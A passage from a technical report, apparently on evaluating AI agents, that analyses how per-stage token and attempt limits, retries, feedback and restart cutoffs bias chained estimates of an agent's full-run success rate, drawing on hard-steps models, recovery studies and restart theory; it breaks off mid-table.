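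Because of the power law, doubling B when success is rare multiplies the full-run rate and both chained estimates by about 2^n. Each chained estimate therefore stays wrong by the same factor until the budget is large enough that success is no longer rare.

### The limit that would give the right answer

Since equal limits are too low and full limits are too high, some limit in between must give the correct rate. Call this the matching limit: the single stage limit, the same for every stage, at which the chained estimate equals the full-run rate. For rare success with exponential costs, it follows from setting the two expressions equal. A limit b at every stage gives b^n / (m1 × ... × mn), so b^n has to equal B^n/n!, and

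b = B / (n!)^(1/n)

| Stages | Equal limits too low by | Full limits too high by | Matching limit as a share of B | Matching limit as a multiple of B/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 0.55 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 10.7 | 24 | 0.45 | 1.81 |
| 9 | 1,068 | 362,880 | 0.24 | 2.17 |

The last column rises slowly. By Stirling's approximation, a standard formula for large factorials, (n!)^(1/n) is close to n/e for large n, where e is about 2.718. The matching limit therefore tends to e times the equal share, but it is still only 2.63 times that share at 100 stages.

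The matching limit depends on how token use is distributed as well as on the number of stages, so a rule such as giving each stage trial about twice its share of the run budget won't hold in general. On the easiest task in the four-stage example, where each stage uses 1 million tokens on average and the run budget B is 4 million, the matching limit is 2.02 million. Suppose instead that each stage uses a fixed half a million tokens, perhaps for reading files, and then an average of another half a million on trial and error. The mean for each stage is still 1 million, the full-run rate is still 0.567 and equal limits still give 0.160, but the matching limit falls to 1.51 million. An evaluator who kept the limit of 2.02 million would report a success rate of 0.82 instead of 0.567.

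Where the milestones are placed can have the same effect. A stage may contain two hard steps in a row with no milestone between them, such as finding a weakness in a program and then writing code that exploits it. For a small limit b, the chance of finishing such a stage is proportional to b² rather than b. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) allow for such steps in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, which uses a model like Carter's. In their model, the chance of completing each step grows as a power of time, and the powers of the steps add up to the power for the whole chain. Four stages with two hidden steps each behave like a chain of eight steps, so the matching limit is 0.38 of B, compared with 0.45 for four simple stages. An evaluator who used 0.45 would overstate the success rate by a factor of 4.4. As the number of hidden steps per stage grows,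 the matching limit falls towards the equal share.

The other extreme is what Hanson and colleagues call a "try-once" step, which succeeds or fails at once, with no second chance. If an agent has one guess at a password and the guess uses almost none of the budget, the pass rate is the same at every limit, so equal limits, full limits and anything in between all give the right answer. The right multiple of the equal share can lie anywhere from 1 to n, depending on whether the stages are closer to this kind or to the kind with many hidden steps, so no multiplier works for every task.

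Published data on how much agents' costs vary give only a rough idea of which distribution to expect. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that on the same coding problem, the most expensive runs generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* cites earlier work in which two identical runs could differ in cost by a factor of 30. The two figures are compatible if one describes a typical problem and the other an extreme case. Exponentially distributed costs would vary more than the typical figure suggests. One run would cost at least three times as much as the other in half of all pairs, and more than 30 times as much in about one pair in 15. Both published figures describe total spending on whole tasks, not the completion costs of stages. An agent that gives up early on a hard problem, for example, spends little but has an infinite completion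 cost. The evaluator therefore has to estimate each stage's distribution from the trials.

### Stages that need different amounts of work

Real stages rarely use the same number of tokens, so an evaluator may want to give longer stages higher limits. For example, a run might have a budget of 10 million tokens and two stages whose token use is exponentially distributed, a short one with a mean of 1 million and a long one with a mean of 9 million.

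| Rule | Limit for the short stage | Limit for the long stage | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits proportional to mean cost | 1M | 9M | 0.400 |
| Equal limits | 5M | 5M | 0.423 |
| Best fixed split | 2.54M | 7.46M | 0.519 |
| Shared budget | – | – | 0.630 |
| Full limits | 10M | 10M | 0.671 |

Limits proportional to the stages' mean costs do worse than equal limits. With proportional limits, each stage's limit equals its mean cost, so each stage passes 63% of the time. Moving about 1.5 million tokens from the long stage to the short one raises the short stage's pass rate to 92% and lowers the long stage's only to 56%, because 1.5 million tokens are a small part of what the long stage needs.

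To find the best fixed split, consider moving a small number of tokens, d, from the limit of stage 2 to the limit of stage 1. Write fi(b) for the slope of stage i's success curve at b. The pass rate of stage 1 rises by d × f1(b1), which is a proportional increase of d × f1(b1)/F1(b1), and the pass rate of stage 2 falls by the corresponding proportion. The move is worth making as long as the increase is larger than the decrease. At the best split no such move helps, so

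f1(b1)/F1(b1) = f2(b2)/F2(b2) = ... = fn(bn)/Fn(bn)

An extra thousand tokens would then raise every stage's pass rate by the same percentage of its current value. In the example, an extra 100,000 tokens would raise either rate by about 0.9% of its value. Only one split meets this condition when costs are exponential. If a success curve has flat stretches and sudden rises, several splits can meet it, some of them poor, so the evaluator has to calculate the product of the pass rates for each.

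If all the stages are very hard, Fi(b) is close to b/mi and its slope is close to 1/mi, so fi(b)/Fi(b) is close to 1/b, which doesn't depend on the mean mi. The best fixed split therefore gives every stage the same limit, even if one stage is a hundred times harder than another. Even with this split, the estimate is too low by a factor of n^n/n!.

In the example with means of 1 million and 9 million tokens, the best split still misses 11 of the 63 percentage points. Of those 11, 7 come from runs in which the long stage needed more than 7.46 million tokens and the short stage left enough unused to cover the excess, as when the stages used 8.5 million and 0.3 million. The other 4 come from runs in which the short stage exceeded its limit and the long stage used fewer tokens than usual. No fixed split can include both kinds of run, because the evaluator has to choose it before the trials begin,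 whereas an agent in a full run can use whatever the earlier stages left. In the sketch with the triangle, the best split is the rectangle that contains the most probability, and it always leaves one piece of the triangle above it and another to its right. A fixed split would lose nothing if one of the two stages always used the same number of tokens. For example, if the short stage always took exactly 1 million, limits of 1 million and 9 million would give the full-run rate.

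Full limits overstate the rate by only four points here, much less than they did with four equal stages. One stage uses most of the budget, so giving it the whole budget is close to what happens in a full run. The upper bound is therefore most useful when the evaluator has good reason to think that a single stage uses most of the budget.

### Limits taken from successful runs

Another approach is to set each stage's limit to the average number of tokens that stage used in successful full runs. This produces limits that are too small. A run can succeed only if all its stages together fit within the budget, so successful runs underrepresent cases where a stage needs many tokens.

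In the four-stage example, where each stage takes 1 million tokens on average and the budget is 4 million, stages in successful runs average 0.66 million. Using that figure as the limit for each stage gives a chained estimate of 5%, but the agent succeeds in 57% of full runs. The bias also makes differences between stages look smaller. In the example with one short and one long stage, the true means are 1 million and 9 million tokens, but the averages in successful runs are 0.93 million and 3.78 million. The ratio between the stages drops from nine to about four, even though 63% of runs succeed.

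When success is rare the difference disappears altogether. The finishing points of the stages are then n random points along the budget, in order. They cut it into n + 1 pieces, one for each stage and one for what is left at the end. No piece has any reason to be longer than another on average, so the average length of each is

B/(n + 1)

With four stages and a budget of 4 million tokens, each hard stage takes an average of about 0.8 million tokens in the runs that succeed, whether it would take 40 million or 40 billion on average without a limit. For n stages, limits set at these averages add up to only n/(n + 1) of the budget, so they understate the success rate even more than equal limits do. They understate it by a factor of (n + 1)^n/n!, which is 26 for four stages, compared with 10.7 for equal limits.

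This result comes from research on evolution. Carter's 1983 paper noted that intelligent life took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, which is similar to the Sun's total lifetime of about 10 billion years. He saw no reason why two unrelated processes should take similar amounts of time, so he proposed that intelligent life normally takes far longer to appear than any star allows. On the few planets where it does appear, it has to do so within the available time, and probably late in it. From the power law, he concluded that about 1/n of the period should remain after the last step.

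In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) works out what the model implies for the individual steps by imagining someone with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks differ enormously in difficulty. The table shows how long each takes on average, first with unlimited time and then in the rare cases where all five open within the hour.

| Lock | Average time with no deadline (hours) | Average time when all five open within an hour (hours) |
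|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

The easy locks take almost their usual time. The fourth and fifth take the same time on average, although one is ten times harder than the other, and the average time left at the end is also the same. Someone who saw only the successes could tell that the first two locks were easy, but could not tell which of the last two was harder.

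According to the general formula in Carter's 2007 paper, the r-th of n hard steps in a successful history is complete, on average, after r/(n + 1) of the available time. Hanson and colleagues extend this to chains that mix easy and hard steps. The easy steps take their usual time, and the hard steps and the time left over at the end share the rest equally. They also point out that researchers introduced the model in 1953, before its use in astronomy, to describe cancer, in which a single cell has to collect several rare mutations within a lifetime. Whether human evolution included hard steps is disputed, but the arithmetic does not depend on it.

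Correcting for the bias cannot recover information that successful runs do not contain. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues estimated the difficulty of steps such as the origin of life from the dates at which they happened on Earth. Because only successful histories produce observers, they divided the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the steps would finish in time. This ruled out very fast steps but not very slow ones, because the corrected probability of the observed dates stays about the same however large the expected times become. Even finding that complex cells appeared 3 billion years ago, more than a billion years earlier than current evidence suggests, would not rule out an expected time of more than 1,000 billion years.

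The bias grows if later events can undo a step. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* adds setbacks to Carter's model and finds that the vulnerable steps then happen faster and closer together in the histories that succeed, because they also have to finish before the next setback. An agent may face similar risks, for example if a defender could discover and cancel a password it has stolen. In its successful runs, the stages between stealing the password and no longer needing it would be very short, so limits based on those times would be even smaller.

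Biologists have only one history to study, a successful one, but an evaluator can also look at failed runs. If 95 out of 100 runs run out of budget in stage 3, that stage is clearly hard for the agent, even if the few successful runs took the same time on it as on every other stage.

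## Retries and recovery within a stage

An agent often fails at a hard stage several times before it passes, and every failed attempt adds to the completion cost. A stage limit therefore also limits how often the agent can fail and still pass. A full run has one such limit, the run budget, which covers failures at all stages together.

An attempt ends when the agent submits its work to a test it can fail, such as by entering an answer or logging in with a stolen password. A retry begins only after an attempt fails. Agents correct many mistakes within an attempt, before any such test. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was looking up a flight and typed the airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed one step later and reopened the airline's page three steps after that. A limit on attempts doesn't count slips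 like this one, but slips and retries both use up a limit on steps or tokens.

### Attempts shared across the run

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, an agent with k attempts fails the stage only when all k of them fail. Its chance of passing is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5, one attempt passes half the time and two attempts pass 75% of the time.

Suppose a task has four such stages and a run budget of eight attempts. Each success moves the agent to the next stage, so the full run succeeds if at least four of the eight attempts do. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, like a coin toss, 163 of the 256 equally likely results contain four or more successes, and the run succeeds about 64% of the time.

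| Attempts allowed | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One per stage | 0.5^4 | 0.063 |
| Two per stage | 0.75^4 | 0.316 |
| Three per stage | 0.875^4 | 0.586 |
| Eight shared by all four stages | 163/256 | 0.637 |
| Eight at every stage | (1 − 0.5^8)^4 | 0.984 |

Allowing two attempts per stage gives the same total as the full run, eight, but the chained estimate is only half the full-run rate. The reason is the same one already proved for tokens. In 82 of the 163 successful runs, at least one stage took three or more attempts, which was possible because other stages took only one. If a trial ends at the first wrong submission, the chained estimate falls to a tenth of the full-run rate.

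No whole number of attempts per stage gives exactly 0.637. Three attempts give slightly less, and four give 0.772. Even three per stage add up to twelve attempts, 50% more than the run has.

The errors grow as success becomes rarer. For small p, the rate for two attempts per stage approaches 16 × p^4, the rate for eight shared attempts approaches 70 × p^4 (there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight succeed), and the rate for eight attempts at every stage approaches 4,096 × p^4. Rationing then makes the estimate too low by a factor of 4.4, and allowing eight attempts at every stage makes it too high by a factor of 59. The factors for exponential costs were 10.7 and 24. They differ because every stage here uses at least one whole attempt, which matters a lot when there are only eight. With hundreds of small attempts, the two sets of factors would be nearly the same.

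### Whether a second attempt is like the first

These figures assume that a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. In practice, a failure might help, for instance if an error message points to the faulty line. It might also mislead the agent, which may keep patching a bad idea because the idea is still in its context. Or both attempts may fail for the same reason.

A common cause of failure can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose that in half of all runs the agent understands a stage correctly and each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, while in the other half it misunderstands the stage and each attempt succeeds 10% of the time. The first attempt succeeds half the time overall. But nine out of ten failures come from runs in which the agent has misunderstood the stage, so the second attempt succeeds only 18% of the time. If this happens independently at each of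 the four stages, the success rate with eight shared attempts is 0.206. An evaluator who correctly measured the first-attempt success rate as 50% and used the formula to calculate the rest would report 0.637, about three times the true rate.

*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, performs after a failed attempt. The researchers gave it 500 real software bugs to fix and ran the official tests on each fix. If a fix failed, they restored the original code and let the agent try again, either with its failed fix and the test output or with neither. They compared the untrained model with two trained versions. One had practised on independent attempts, using a method called GRPO, and the other had also practised recovering from failed ones, using the researchers' own method, FC-SWE.

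| Version of the model | First attempt | Second attempt, failure not shown | Second attempt, failure shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.9% | 13.7% | 11.6% |
| Trained on independent attempts | 38.9% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Trained to recover | 41.7% | 17.0% | 19.0% |

The second-attempt rates count only bugs that the first attempt failed to fix. The first two versions did worse when shown the failure, and the third did better. Each comparison rests on roughly 900 to 1,100 failed first attempts, and by a rough calculation all three differences are smaller than twice their standard errors, so the direction for any one version is uncertain. What the message contains may matter more than whether the agent receives one. The version trained to recover fixed 15.7% of the bugs when shown only the failed fix, which was less than when shown nothing, and 20.4% when shown only the test output. This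 fits the idea that the test output helps the agent and its own failed work misleads it. These results come from a model with four billion parameters, so they are a weak guide to how much today's leading models gain from the same information.

Every version did much worse on the second attempt than on the first, whether or not it was shown the failure. Liufu and colleagues continued to eleven attempts, always showing the failure. The table gives the results for the version trained to recover. The success rate of the latest attempt is calculated from their counts.

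| Attempts allowed | Bugs fixed so far | Success rate of the latest attempt | Bugs fixed if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.7% | 41.7% | 42% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 19.0% | 66% |
| 3 | 57.1% | 9.2% | 80% |
| 5 | 63.0% | 5.9% | 93% |
| 11 | 70.7% | 1.6% | 99.7% |

Much of this decline probably comes from differences between the bugs. The agent fixes the easy ones first, so the bugs left for later attempts are harder, even if the chance of fixing any given bug stays the same. An evaluator who tests one stage has only one task, but its start states can also differ in difficulty, and so can the agent's understanding of the stage. In either case, the remedy is to let the agent retry within the trial and record the resources it uses, instead of measuring one attempt and calculating the others.

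Retries also fix fewer bugs per token. Allowing eleven attempts instead of one multiplied average token use per bug by 5.4, from 1.89 million to 10.17 million, but raised the share of bugs fixed by a factor of only 1.7. In a full run, an agent that keeps retrying a stage it has misunderstood uses tokens that the later stages need.

### Failures that the agent does not notice

An agent retries only if it receives a signal that it has failed. In the bug-fixing experiment, the researchers ran the tests and reported the result to the agent, but in a full run there is often nobody to do this.

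Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, measured how often an agent repairs its own mistakes with no such help. They ran the small model Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks of long tasks with software tools, and a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, marked the erroneous steps and judged whether later steps repaired them. About 84% of runs contained an error. The agent later repaired 18.7% of the erroneous steps, but repaired every error in only 14.2% of the runs that contained any. On the harder benchmark, τ²-Bench, where the agent also has to follow a company's rules, it repaired every error in only 3.4% of such runs.

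One of their examples shows why an agent can miss an error. A user wanted a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 yuan, and the agent set it to 20,000 dollars. The software accepted the number, so the agent saw the mistake only when it reread its own work, and corrected the limit to $2,857.14. Ordinary training on task outcomes made such errors rarer but hardly changed the share that the agent repaired. Training on recoveries raised the share of repaired steps by another 2.5 percentage points. A model that makes fewer errors is therefore not necessarily better at repairing them, and its first-attempt success rate is weak evidence of how well it will do on retries.

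The four-stage example shows how much this can matter. Let q be the probability that the agent notices a failure, and assume that after an unnoticed failure it moves on and the run is lost (unless it later returns to repair the stage, which this calculation leaves out). With unlimited attempts, it passes a stage with probability

p / (1 − (1 − p) × q)

For p = 0.5 and q = 0.5, this is two in three. Eight shared attempts then give a full-run success rate of 0.192 instead of 0.637. Unlimited attempts would raise it only to 0.198.

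Suppose the grader in each stage trial reports every failure to the agent, so the agent notices them all. The trials then give 0.316 with two attempts per stage and 0.984 with eight. The two-attempt limits add up to the run budget, so 0.316 should be a lower bound on the full-run rate, but it is too high by a factor of 1.6. The grader has given the agent information that it lacks in the full run, and no choice of stage limit corrects for that in general.

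McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of such feedback in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by comparing runs with and without it. On HealthBench, the feedback was the number of points an answer had earned. The table shows how many percentage points the agents gained between their first submission and the highest level they reached, and how many submissions they needed to reach 90% of that gain.

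| Benchmark | Gain with feedback | Gain without | Submissions needed with feedback | Submissions needed without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 | 13 | 12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 | 3 | 4 |
| HealthBench Hard | 15.7 | 12.7 | 3 | 3 |
| TerminalBench | 12.4 | 8.4 | 5 | 14 |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 | 3 | 3 |

Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the agents had no tools and so could not check their answers. Part of that gain may come from elimination, since an agent told its answer is wrong can try its next guess. The researchers excluded multiple-choice questions for this reason. On SWE-Bench Pro, the agents could run code, and feedback added only about three points. Feedback had a statistically significant effect on success only on these two benchmarks. The researchers credited each run with its best submission, which also inflates the gains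 without feedback.

Feedback helps an agent stop as well as continue. On TerminalBench, 34.5% of runs without feedback used the whole budget of 10 million tokens, compared with 13.2% of runs with feedback. Some of the difference arises because runs with feedback ended at the first correct submission, while agents without feedback had to continue. In a full run, an agent that doesn't know it has passed a stage may likewise spend tokens on checking and polishing, which leaves fewer for the next stage.

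Failure is more obvious in some stages than in others. An agent that tries a stolen password can see whether the login worked, so a grader that reports the failure adds no information. The agent gets no such signal when it writes a report or chooses a plan. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, as with running code or a formal proof. Similarly, a stage trial should give the agent whatever the real environment would reveal, but not the grader's verdict. Højmark and colleagues ended the trial at the first wrong submission, which keeps the verdict from the agent but also prevents retries it would have made on its own.

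### Recoveries that a tight limit cuts off

An agent that notices a mistake still needs room in the stage limit to repair it. Duan and colleagues studied 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks and found 1,403 errors. Two language models marked the errors independently, and the researchers checked every one. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%) without help. The rate was 33% on the web tasks, and on the desktop tasks it ranged from 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are far above the 18.7% that Li and Cai report, but the agents in the Duan study used stronger models. Duan and colleagues also treat a series of failed repairs as part of one error, whereas Li and Cai count each erroneous step.

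Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps from error to repair on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Agents typically noticed an error after about one step, but the time they then took to repair it varied more. The longest recoveries took 78 steps on a desktop task and 48 on a web task.

If a desktop stage takes ten steps without errors and the evaluator allows twelve, an agent that makes one error has room for only about half of the recoveries it would eventually have made. It loses the trials with difficult errors, so the lost half is not random. The published recovery durations also leave out errors still unrepaired when the run ended. The agents might have repaired some of those with more time, so the true durations are probably longer than the medians suggest. A stage trial that reaches its limit is likewise censored, which means it shows only that completing the stage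 would take more than the limit allows.

Losing these recoveries matters because one unrepaired error is often enough to make a task fail. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired only some, and 21% when they repaired none.

Separate trials may also remove an agent's chance to learn from earlier repairs. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type in the same run, but from only 48% of later errors of other types. The agents may have learned from the first repair, or some types of error may simply be easy to repair, even without that experience. If learning explains part of the difference, a trial that starts from a human-written state underestimates how well the agent would handle a familiar error late in a full run.

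An evaluator can set a retry limit from data on how many attempts each step takes. Heuillet and Peddiraju (2026), in *CIPHER*, built an agent that analyses business data by writing code, running it and repairing it if it fails. The first attempt produced working code for 86.9% of steps on Infi-DA-Bench and 59.7% on InsightBench. By the second retry, at least 99% of steps had succeeded on both benchmarks, so the researchers capped the repair loop at three rounds.

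Retries on InsightBench succeeded more often than first attempts. If every attempt had succeeded at the first-attempt rate of 59.7%, at least one of three attempts would have passed 93.5% of the time. To reach 99%, the retries must have succeeded about 84% of the time. In the bug-fixing experiment, however, second attempts succeeded less than half as often as first ones. This is probably because code that fails to run usually produces an error message that identifies the fault, while a failed test may show only that the fix was wrong.

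"Success" in this count means only that the code ran. The agent's best version still got about 18% of the answers wrong on Infi-DA-Bench and found only about half of the expected insights on InsightBench. If a milestone required a correct result, three rounds might be far too few. The 1% of steps that still fail can also add up. If a task has 20 steps and each has a 1% chance of exhausting its retries, the agent gets through all of them only 82% of the time.

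One clear advantage of the cap for an evaluator is that it is part of the agent, so it applies in full runs as well as in single-step trials. A trial with three rounds therefore reproduces a real limit. If an evaluator put the same cap on an agent that normally retries until its budget runs out, the cap would ration its attempts, as in the four-stage example.

### Setting the number of attempts for a million steps

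In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used per-step success rates to decide how many attempts to allow. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A single wrong move counted as failure.

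The researchers made a separate request to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move, giving it the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They repeated the request for each move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. These repeated requests differ from retries because the model did not see its earlier answers and was not told whether they were right. Voting takes the place of a grader, and it works if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one.

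If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For a task with s steps, raising this to the power s gives the probability that every move is right. The smallest k that reaches a target probability t is

ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

rounded up. The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With an error rate of one in 1,000, for example, a single answer per move would practically never solve the puzzle, a lead of two votes would solve it 35% of the time and a lead of three would solve it 99.9% of the time. With an error rate of one in ten, the researchers would have needed a lead of eight for a 95% chance.

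To find p, the researchers tested the model on randomly chosen moves, each starting from the position that a perfect player would have reached. Treating each move as a stage, they multiplied the success rates over a million stages and used the product to choose the number of attempts, setting k = 3. When they then ran the whole task, the agent made every move correctly.

The estimate held for a task with several favourable properties, and few realistic tasks have even one of them. The model saw no history beyond the previous move, so a sampled move was the same problem in a trial as in the full run. The task had one correct path, and the researchers knew every position on it. Each move got as many votes as it needed, so no stage had a fixed limit.

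The model's errors might still not have been independent. The researchers gave it the same 10,000 sampled moves twice, and it never got the same move wrong both times. This is encouraging, but it can't rule out a few moves that the model nearly always gets wrong. With zero cases in 10,000, the true share could still be as high as about 0.03%, or some 300 moves in the full puzzle, and one such move is enough to ruin the run.

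The full run did contain moves of this kind. If errors were independent, at most one or two moves in the million should have had a wrong answer in both of the first two votes, but the researchers found considerably more when they accepted every response. Errors were much more common in responses longer than about 700 tokens, where the model tended to repeat itself. They therefore discarded long and badly formatted responses and asked again, which removed many of the double errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting. A cap of ten rounds per move would have stopped the run there. Nearly all of the total cost came from the first three rounds, so a budget shared across stages can cover a rare stage like this at almost no extra cost.

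### Failures that rule out another attempt

Some failures make a retry impossible. An account may lock after too many wrong passwords, a chemical sample may be used up, or an email may already have reached the wrong person. The formula with q also covers these cases if q is the probability that the agent can try again after a failure. As with unnoticed failures, a larger budget then helps little.

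Evaluators can easily miss this in a stage trial, because they usually reset the environment between trials, and some, like Liufu and colleagues, reset it between attempts. Resetting is harmless when the agent is fixing a bug in a copy of the code, because in a full run it could restore the copy itself. It is a mistake when the agent could not undo the failure in a full run. Suppose that one stage in the four-stage example allows only one attempt. The agent passes that stage with probability 0.5 and the other three within the remaining seven attempts with probability 0.773, so the full-run rate is 0.387. An evaluator who reset the environment after each failure and allowed eight attempts at every stage would still report 0.984.

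A limit of this kind is real, so the evaluator should copy it into the stage trial, even when the other limits there are generous. This is harder when several stages share the limit. Suppose that two stages require logins to the same account, each login attempt succeeds half the time, and the third wrong password locks the account for good. If a correct login doesn't reset the count, the agent can make at most two mistakes across both stages, and it passes both with probability 11/16, or 0.69. Separate trials start with the count at zero, so each one allows two mistakes and passes 87.5% of the time, which gives a chained estimate of 0.77. The stages share an allowance of mistakes just as they share a token budget, so to reproduce the limit, the start state of the second trial has to include the wrong passwords the agent entered in the first stage.

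## Abandoning an attempt and starting again

An agent that is stuck on a stage can continue with its earlier work still visible to it, or it can restart. A restart discards the attempt and begins again from a clean start state, with no memory of the failure. The agent loses any progress it had made, so restarting helps only if a new attempt is more likely to succeed than continuing the old one.

Suppose 30% of attempts at a stage finish at 1 million tokens, 20% finish at 10 million and 50% never finish. An attempt still running after 1 million tokens has a 29% chance of ever finishing (0.2/0.7), and would need another 9 million tokens to do so. A fresh attempt has a 30% chance of finishing within 1 million. With a budget of 10 million tokens, an agent that makes one long attempt succeeds half the time. An agent that stops each attempt at 1 million can make ten, and has a 97% chance that at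 least one succeeds (1 − 0.7^10).

### The best cutoff

The same problem arises with randomised algorithms, which make random choices and so take a different time on each run. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman solved it in 1993. If the distribution of the completion cost T is known and attempts are independent, the best strategy is to stop every attempt at the same cutoff c. An attempt then costs E[min(T, c)] on average, because it ends at T or at c, whichever comes first. It succeeds with probability P(T ≤ c), so the agent needs 1/P(T ≤ c) attempts on average. The expected cost of one success is therefore

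E[min(T, c)] / P(T ≤ c)

as Scaman (2023) restates it in *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities*. The best cutoff is the one that makes this ratio smallest. For the stage above:

| Cutoff | Average cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Expected cost of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1M | 0.3 | 3.3M |
| 8M | 5.9M | 0.3 | 19.7M |
| 10M | 7.3M | 0.5 | 14.6M |
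| 50M | 27.3M | 0.5 | 54.6M |

*Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) gives a short proof that one fixed cutoff is enough. After a failed attempt, the agent faces the same problem it faced at the start, so the same cutoff is still best. This holds only if the failure reveals nothing new, and the paper also assumes that starting an attempt uses no resources.

A new attempt often uses extra tokens because the agent may have to read files or rebuild its working environment. If this preparation takes s tokens per attempt, s is added to the numerator of the ratio. In the example, short attempts remain the better choice until s reaches 8.45 million. Preparation could take that many tokens if the agent can't return to the start of the stage and has to redo all the earlier stages. When the budget counts total tokens, a restart also saves some, because it drops the long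 history that the agent would otherwise reread at every step.

Whether any cutoff helps depends on the distribution of runtimes. Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, cites the test that restarts help if, at some point in an attempt, the expected remaining time is greater than the expected time for a new attempt. This is often true of heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few attempts take far longer than the rest. It is never true if the runtime is equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed range. If runtimes are exponential, restarts neither help nor harm, so the success rates calculated earlier for four exponential stages hold whether or not the agent restarts, provided that restarting itself takes no time.

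Lorenz also finds that when costs are log-normal, another common pattern, restarting gains little unless at least about one attempt in six costs more than 2.2 times the median. Agents' costs on the same problem typically vary less than that, so restarts are likely to help mainly with attempts that would never finish.

A badly chosen cutoff can be much worse than none. In the earlier example, a stage takes half a million tokens of reading and an average of half a million of trial and error, so a success uses 1 million tokens on average without restarts. With a cutoff of 600,000, it uses an average of 3.3 million, because each new attempt repeats the reading and leaves only 100,000 tokens for trial and error.

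### Cost per success

Evaluators already measure the ratio that Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman minimise. AISI and the AI security company Irregular call it the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With N attempts stopped at c, the total cost is about N × E[min(T, c)] and the number of successes is about N × P(T ≤ c), so the cost per success is about E[min(T, c)] / P(T ≤ c).

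On difficult cyber tasks, both organisations found that the cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget per attempt grows. Hardly any attempts succeed on a very small budget, while on a very large one, most of the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal error or met a problem it can't solve. AISI suggests choosing a budget by finding where the cost per success is lowest.

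The curve can have more than one low point. In the example, it is lowest at a cutoff of 1 million tokens, rises to 24.3 million just below a cutoff of 10 million, and then drops to 14.6 million. An evaluator who tried only cutoffs of 8 and 10 million would conclude that allowing longer attempts reduces the total number of tokens used.

A curve drawn from a whole set of tasks is also a poor guide to a particular stage. Suppose half the tasks always take 1 million tokens and half always take 10 million. A cutoff of 1 million then uses an average of 2 million tokens per success, while a cutoff of 10 million uses 5.5 million. The lower cutoff looks better, but repeated attempts at that length would never solve the harder half. Some of the AISI tasks described earlier were of this sort.

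### When nobody knows the distribution

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman also found a sequence of cutoffs that works reasonably well for any distribution. In multiples of some shortest attempt, it runs

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ...

Each extension of the sequence repeats all the lengths so far and then adds the next power of two. This divides the budget about equally among the lengths. The first 15 attempts, for example, include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets 8 units. The agent therefore uses a fair share of its budget on whichever length suits the task.

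A sequence of cutoffs chosen in advance can have an expected running time that exceeds the best single cutoff's by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the best cutoff's expected time. No such sequence can improve on that factor for every distribution with the same best expected time, but Scaman gives a randomised strategy that does better in some cases, such as when the running time hardly varies.

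The guarantee is too loose to plan a budget with. If the shortest attempt is 1 million tokens, the bound that Scaman quotes comes to more than 4 billion tokens for the example stage. The expected token use is 4.1 million, only a little above the optimum of 3.3 million. But if the shortest attempt is 100,000 tokens, expected use rises to about 22 million, because the sequence uses most of its tokens on attempts too short to succeed. Some of that waste is avoidable because, as Ashur and Har-Peled point out, an attempt can be paused at its cutoff and resumed when the sequence reaches a longer one. An agent's software could do this by saving the history and the environment.

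### Failures that every attempt shares

The ten short attempts did so well because each had a new 30% chance. Suppose instead that the stage needs a server address that the agent should have written down earlier, and that half of the start states lack it. Every attempt from a state without the address fails, because restarting returns the agent to the same state. From the states that have it, 60% of attempts finish at 1 million tokens and 40% at 10 million. A single trial from a randomly chosen start state still finishes at 1 million tokens 30% of the time, at 10 million 20% of the time, and never 50% of the time.

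The table shows four cases that all produce those single-trial results.

| What attempts from the same start state have in common | Ten attempts of 1M | One attempt of 10M |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.97 | 0.50 |
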